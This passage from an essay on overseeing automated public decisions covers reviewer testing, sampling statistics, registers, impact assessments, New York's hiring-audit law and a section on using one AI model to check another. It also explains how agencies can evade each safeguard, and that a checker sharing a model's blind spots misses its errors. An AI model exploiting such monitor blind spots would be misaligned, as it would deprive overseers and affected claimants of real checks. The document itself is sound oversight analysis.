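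### Testing the system together with its reviewers

Testing the software alone does not show how well officials will decide with its help. Green suggests starting with cheap experiments on members of the public to find designs that obviously fail, then testing the better designs on the officials who would use them. An agency should adopt the system only if these tests suggest that decisions will improve, and should keep measuring the quality of decisions afterwards.

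The hardship agency could take old claims that experts have carefully rechecked and have some clerks decide them alone and others with the model. The smaller the improvement it hopes to detect, the more claims it needs. Suppose clerks get 10 per cent of claims wrong alone and 5 per cent wrong with the model. For a four-in-five chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard, each group must decide about 430 claims. At twenty minutes a claim, that takes about 290 hours, which is little for an agency that settles 3,000 claims a day. If the error rates are 5 and 4 per cent, each group needs about 6,700 claims, and the test takes nearly 4,500 hours. The objection about cost is therefore weak when a vendor promises a large improvement, but much stronger when the promised improvement is small.

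Such a test is easiest to pass under good conditions, because experienced volunteers in a quiet room may catch mistakes that tired staff with a daily target will miss. The EDPS wants outside auditors to check the real working conditions as well, including how many alerts reviewers receive, how much time they have and whether their managers welcome disagreement. It cites an external audit which found that police followed the recommendations of Viogén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases. Like the recruiter's 98 per cent, that figure justifies investigation but does not prove deference. The EDPS suggests that organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations plan their safeguards as if the software decided alone.

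### Deciding a sample again

An agency can also estimate its error rate by having people decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the software's result, which they might otherwise follow. The EDPS describes a similar arrangement as the parallel form of the "four-eyes principle", in which two people judge a case separately. In the sequential form, the second person checks the first person's answer, which is quicker but can lead the second person to repeat the first person's mistake.

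Let *p* be the true share of decisions that are wrong and *n* the number in the sample. The chance that the sample contains no wrong decisions is:

$$(1-p)^n$$

Suppose the agency wants to show that fewer than 1 per cent of its decisions are wrong. It needs a sample large enough that, if the true rate were 1 per cent or more, it would have at most a 5 per cent chance of finding no errors:

$$0.99^n\leq 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\geq\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.1$$

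The agency therefore needs to review 299 cases. If it finds no errors, it can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. If it finds one error, it needs a sample of 473 to reach the same conclusion. The required sample size hardly depends on how many claims the agency settles, so 299 cases are about as adequate for three million decisions as for 30,000. Reviewing 299 cases at twenty minutes each takes about 100 hours.

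When the second decision differs from the software's, the person may be wrong, so somebody else has to settle the disagreement. The person and the software may also agree and both be wrong. In the Australian compliance scheme that unlawfully cancelled job seekers' payments, staff checked decisions against out-of-date business rules and found no problems. The people deciding again should work from the law and the original documents, and some of them should come from outside the agency.

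An agency also learns little about small groups from a clean sample. If seasonal workers make 2 per cent of claims, a sample of 299 will include about six of them, and the agency could be wrongly refusing a third of all seasonal workers without anyone noticing. To draw the same conclusion about seasonal workers, it needs to check 299 of their files. The EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It also points out that sampling usually happens after decisions have taken effect, so the harm may already have occurred. An agency can reduce that problem by holding refusals until it has checked the sample.

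An agency that wants a good result can leave claims it calls "complex" out of the sample or count only refusals overturned on appeal as errors. Someone other than the managers responsible for the system should therefore draw the sample and decide what counts as an error before seeing the results.

Reviewers need a different test, such as the one used in airport security. Threat Image Projection software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the operator whether she caught them. An agency can likewise plant faulty claims in its clerks' queue to estimate how many mistakes they catch and give them the feedback that reviewers often lack. This works only while the planted claims look real. If they all contain an impossible date of birth, for example, clerks will learn to look for that error.

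Sampling also gives reviewers a more manageable task. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), workshop participants had twenty minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 student answers. Many tried to check every answer, which left less than fifteen seconds for each, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

### Handing over the uncertain cases

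An agency can have the software send a person the cases with the lowest confidence scores, instead of choosing cases at random. Suppose the hardship model gets 150 of a day's 3,000 claims wrong, and clerks correct 40 per cent of the wrong results they check but overturn 3 per cent of the right ones. As before, they would add more errors than they corrected if they checked every claim. Now suppose they check only the 300 claims with the lowest scores, and 90 of those are wrong. They would correct 36 mistakes and add about six, leaving about 120 wrong decisions that day.

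The other 60 mistakes are among the 2,700 claims that no clerk sees. A confidence score usually indicates how closely a case resembles past cases with a particular outcome. If officials used to refuse people with irregular earnings who were entitled to the payment, the model will refuse such people with a high confidence score. The score may also be high for a kind of claim that was absent from the training data, because the model was not trained to recognise unfamiliar claims.

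Confidence scores that are accurate on average can still be wrong for particular groups. Suppose the model gives a score of 90 per cent to its results on 1,000 claims, and 900 of them are right. The scores look perfect overall, but the model may have been right on 846 of 900 claims from people with steady jobs (94 per cent) and on only 54 of 100 from seasonal workers. The agency would need to check the scores separately for each group, and could do so only for groups it had thought of.

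It is safer to add triggers for handing a case to a person that do not depend on the model's estimate of its own confidence. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that alerts an official when income records conflict with what the claimant declared. It warns that software will not hand over difficult cases unless someone has built it to do so. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats handover as the least demanding kind of effective oversight, easier than spotting errors or getting people and AI together to outperform either alone. Handover still requires someone who understands the situation well enough to take over. An agency can also defeat it by quietly raising the threshold whenever the clerks' queue grows too long.

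### Registers and disclosure

Nobody outside an agency can test or challenge a system they do not know about. Registers are meant to solve this by listing the agency's systems, what each one decides and the law that permits it. Journalists and claimants' associations can then ask further questions.

Australian agencies must by law publish information about how they make decisions. In October 2025 the country's Information Commissioner reviewed the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions (OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*). Four disclosed that they automated decisions, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. Nine mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they made any, and ten did not mention them. None had published a policy on when and how it used automation.

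Some of the 19 agencies may have had nothing to disclose, because an agency with authority to automate may not use it. But the reviewers found outside evidence that two probably had automation to disclose. One had stated publicly that it used no AI without human oversight, while its online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement could still be true, since a fee calculator need not involve AI. The Commissioner therefore recommended that agencies disclose every kind of automation, including simple calculators, list the decisions affected, and give examples that people can understand.

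People can learn from a register that an algorithm exists and still be unable to check its results. IDM names the health department as one of the four agencies that disclosed automated decisions, but the department ran the aged-care algorithm for most of a year without letting the public see how answers determined funding.

New York City publishes an annual list of its algorithmic tools, and a city spokesman said the March 2026 edition documented a record number. City & State (2026) reports that the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools. The record could therefore reflect more tools, more honest reporting or both. An auditor could learn more by comparing the list with the city's software purchases, although this would miss tools that staff had built or obtained for free.

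### Impact assessments

An impact assessment requires an agency to consider possible harm before using a system. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete a scored questionnaire and publish the results. The score places the system at one of four levels, with stricter duties at higher levels. In the 2021 version that Green examined, a person had to make the final decision at the two highest levels.

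In the early 2020s, the scheme put a system in the third level if it scored above half the maximum. A department that did well enough on the questions about safeguards could reduce its score by 15 per cent. A system at 58 per cent of the maximum would then fall below 50 per cent and into the second level, where software could decide without a person. Rewarding safeguards is reasonable because they reduce risk when they work. But the department assessed itself, and could earn the reduction by describing procedures that nobody had tested.

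Publishing the assessment makes exaggeration riskier, since a union or opposition politician can compare the answers with what staff do. The assessment would be stronger if it had to include results from the tests of software and reviewers that Green proposes. Without those results, officials can fill in the form honestly and still be wrong about how well their reviewers perform.

A newer template by Gaube and colleagues covers who does what in more detail. It separates three layers of oversight: people who deal with individual outputs as they appear, people who watch the system's behaviour over weeks or months and can have it redesigned, and people who enforce laws and contracts. For each layer, the organisation records what information the overseers receive, what they are allowed to do and how they pass on problems they cannot solve. The team tried the template on hiring, air traffic control,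 insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found that two people were formally responsible for oversight, so each might assume the other was checking.

Australia's employment department had a similar gap: lawyers and policy staff each relied on the other to notice that the law had changed. A template might have exposed this, but the framework's developers applied the template themselves and have not shown that organisations using it make fewer harmful mistakes.

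### New York's hiring audits

In an outside audit, someone with technical skill examines the system on behalf of people who lack that skill. New York City's Local Law 144 was an early attempt to make such audits compulsory for private employers. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also post the results publicly and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

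The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If the tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 has met its duty to audit, although it may still be breaking anti-discrimination laws. The ratio also does not show whether the tool selects people who can do the job.

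Few employers seem to have published the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that replace an employer's judgement or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. As under Article 22, an employer that says its recruiters make the final decision can conclude that the duty does not apply to it.

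The city did little to test such conclusions. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the review called enforcement "ineffective" and found faults in how the city handled complaints and checked employers' compliance. The comptroller's newsletter, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, adds that the city had particular trouble identifying breaches when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Candidates cannot complain about a tool they do not know about, so a regulator that waits for complaints will mostly miss the employers that disclose nothing. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to adopt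 most of the comptroller's recommendations.

New York's auditors are also in an awkward position, because the employer or its software supplier chooses and pays them. Evaluators inside AI laboratories have a similar problem when they depend on a developer's invitation. A regulator could instead appoint the auditor and charge the company a fee. It could also demand records from a random sample of large employers, whether or not they admitted to using a covered tool.

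The EDPS summarises a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux called "institutionalised distrust", which assumes that overseers may be biased, mistaken or too close to those they oversee. Laux would limit their terms or rotate them, involve several people in each decision, and give each body a narrow mandate. He would also require organisations to justify their systems in writing, disclose how well their oversight performs in tests and answer for it in court. One drawback of rotation is that a new auditor may need months to learn a complicated system. The EDPS warns that the whole approach may fail in an organisation whose shared habits are biased, because several people with the same bias will not correct one another.

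### From one appeal to many

An appeal can correct a decision even if nobody understands the model, as long as the person hearing it decides the case afresh. But a successful appeal normally changes the outcome only for the person who appealed. If a fault makes the hardship agency wrongly refuse 2,000 people, and 1 per cent of them appeal and win, the agency pays those 20 people and still owes money to the other 1,980.

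An agency can also prevent successful appeals from affecting other cases. During Robodebt, members of Australia's administrative tribunal repeatedly held that averaging income could not prove a debt. The government accepted these rulings in individual cases and did not appeal to the level at which the tribunal published its decisions, and the scheme continued. A better rule would require an agency that loses an appeal to find out whether the same fault affected others, and to reopen their cases without waiting for them to apply. The EDPS similarly suggests that organisations collect complaints and reports from the people affected and look for patterns across groups.

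An ombudsman can look for such patterns because he can demand documents that no appellant would see. The Australian inquiries into aged care and job seekers' payments depended on this power. But the agency can decline to do what he recommends, as the health department did with the override.

Courts can give orders, and some let organisations sue on behalf of a group or the public. Dutch organisations brought such a case against SyRI, a government system that combined official records to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the law authorising SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not verify how the system worked. The organisations did not have to find someone SyRI had wrongly flagged, which would have been very hard because people did not know when it had flagged them.

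People find it easier to act together when they learn about a problem at the same time. In August 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades after the pandemic had prevented exams. According to the EDPS, about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change the algorithm, and when the Royal Statistical Society offered to help, Ofqual demanded non-disclosure agreements. But students received their results on the same morning and could compare them with the predictions. They protested, and the government abandoned the algorithm within days. Benefit claimants seldom have the chance to act together in this way, because they receive their refusals separately.

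### Stopping a system, and letting approval expire

The power to stop a system is of little use if its holder waits ten months to use it, as happened with Australian job seekers' payments. Agencies could decide in advance what result will trigger a pause. Suppose the hardship agency has 299 decisions made again each month and agrees to suspend automatic refusals if it finds eight or more errors. If the true error rate is 1 per cent, it will suspend refusals by chance about once in seven years. If the rate has risen to 5 per cent, it will find at least eight errors about 98 per cent of the time. During the pause, it can keep making automatic payments while clerks handle the refusals, so that the investigation does not harm claimants.

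This power should belong to someone who does not have to meet the agency's savings target, because a manager whose budget depends on the system will be tempted to ask for another sample.

If approval for a system expires after three years, the agency must show that the system still works, and critics no longer have to prove that it does harm. This suits learned models particularly well, because a changing economy can make an accurate model inaccurate even if nobody alters it. But renewal may become automatic. By the third year, the agency may have dismissed the clerks who could do the work by hand, and legislators will not vote to stop people's payments. The deadline is therefore credible only if the agency keeps enough trained staff, or another system, to take over, which costs money even in years when the replacement isn't needed.

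### Using AI to check AI

Software can check every decision, which would be too expensive to do with clerks. A second model might read each refusal, compare it with the claimant's documents and flag apparent mistakes. In Anthropic's tests of its programming agent, an AI classifier stopped far more of the dangerous commands than human testers did.

A second model helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the hardship model makes 150 mistakes a day and a checking model catches 80 per cent of them, leaving 30. Now suppose the agency trained both models on the same 60,000 old claims, and both learned to treat refusals of people with irregular earnings as normal. If 100 of the 150 mistakes are refusals of this kind, the checker catches none of them and 80 per cent of the other 50, leaving 110. The agency may also trust the 100 wrongful refusals more than before, because both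 models gave the same result.

Using models from different companies does not remove the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of many language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The study used test questions, not benefit claims, so the rate could differ in an agency, but buying a checker from another supplier is not enough to make it independent.

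A checker is more useful when it has different information or a different task. It could compare declared wages with payroll records, or run each claim twice with only the nationality changed and report any difference. People can test the checker with planted errors. When they decide a sample of claims again, they should include some that the checker passed, because a checker that flags nothing may have had no errors to find or may have missed them all. Laux's principles would require the agency to disclose that its oversight relies on AI, so that it could not present a second model to the public as a human safeguard.

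### Matching remedies to problems

The remedies address different causes of opacity and provide different powers, and an organisation that wants to avoid scrutiny can evade each one in a different way.

| Remedy | Opacity or missing power it addresses | Common way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Public approval before use | Secrecy; power to set the rule | Leave the main choice out of the report |
| Joint tests of software and reviewers | A model too complex to follow; an override that may not work | Test under better conditions than staff will have |
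| Blind re-decision and planted errors | A model too complex to follow | Exclude awkward cases or plant obvious errors |
| Handover of uncertain cases | Power to override | Raise the threshold when the queue grows |
| Registers | Secrecy | Report nothing, or list only what counts as AI |
| Impact assessments | Power to set the rule; duty to answer for it | Describe safeguards that nobody has tested |
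| Outside audits | Lack of skill; secrecy, if the auditor has access | Decide that the tool falls outside the law |
| Appeals, ombudsmen and group claims | Power to override afterwards; duty to answer for the result | Correct one case and keep the rule |
| Suspension and expiry | Power to stop the system | Become too dependent on the system to stop it |
| AI that checks AI | Too many cases for people to check | Use a checker with the same blind spots |

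An agency that can adopt only one of these remedies should probably start by re-deciding a random sample of cases. A hundred hours of work would give it an estimate of its error rate. A council could use that estimate when voting on the system, an ombudsman could compare it with complaints, and a court could ask to see it.
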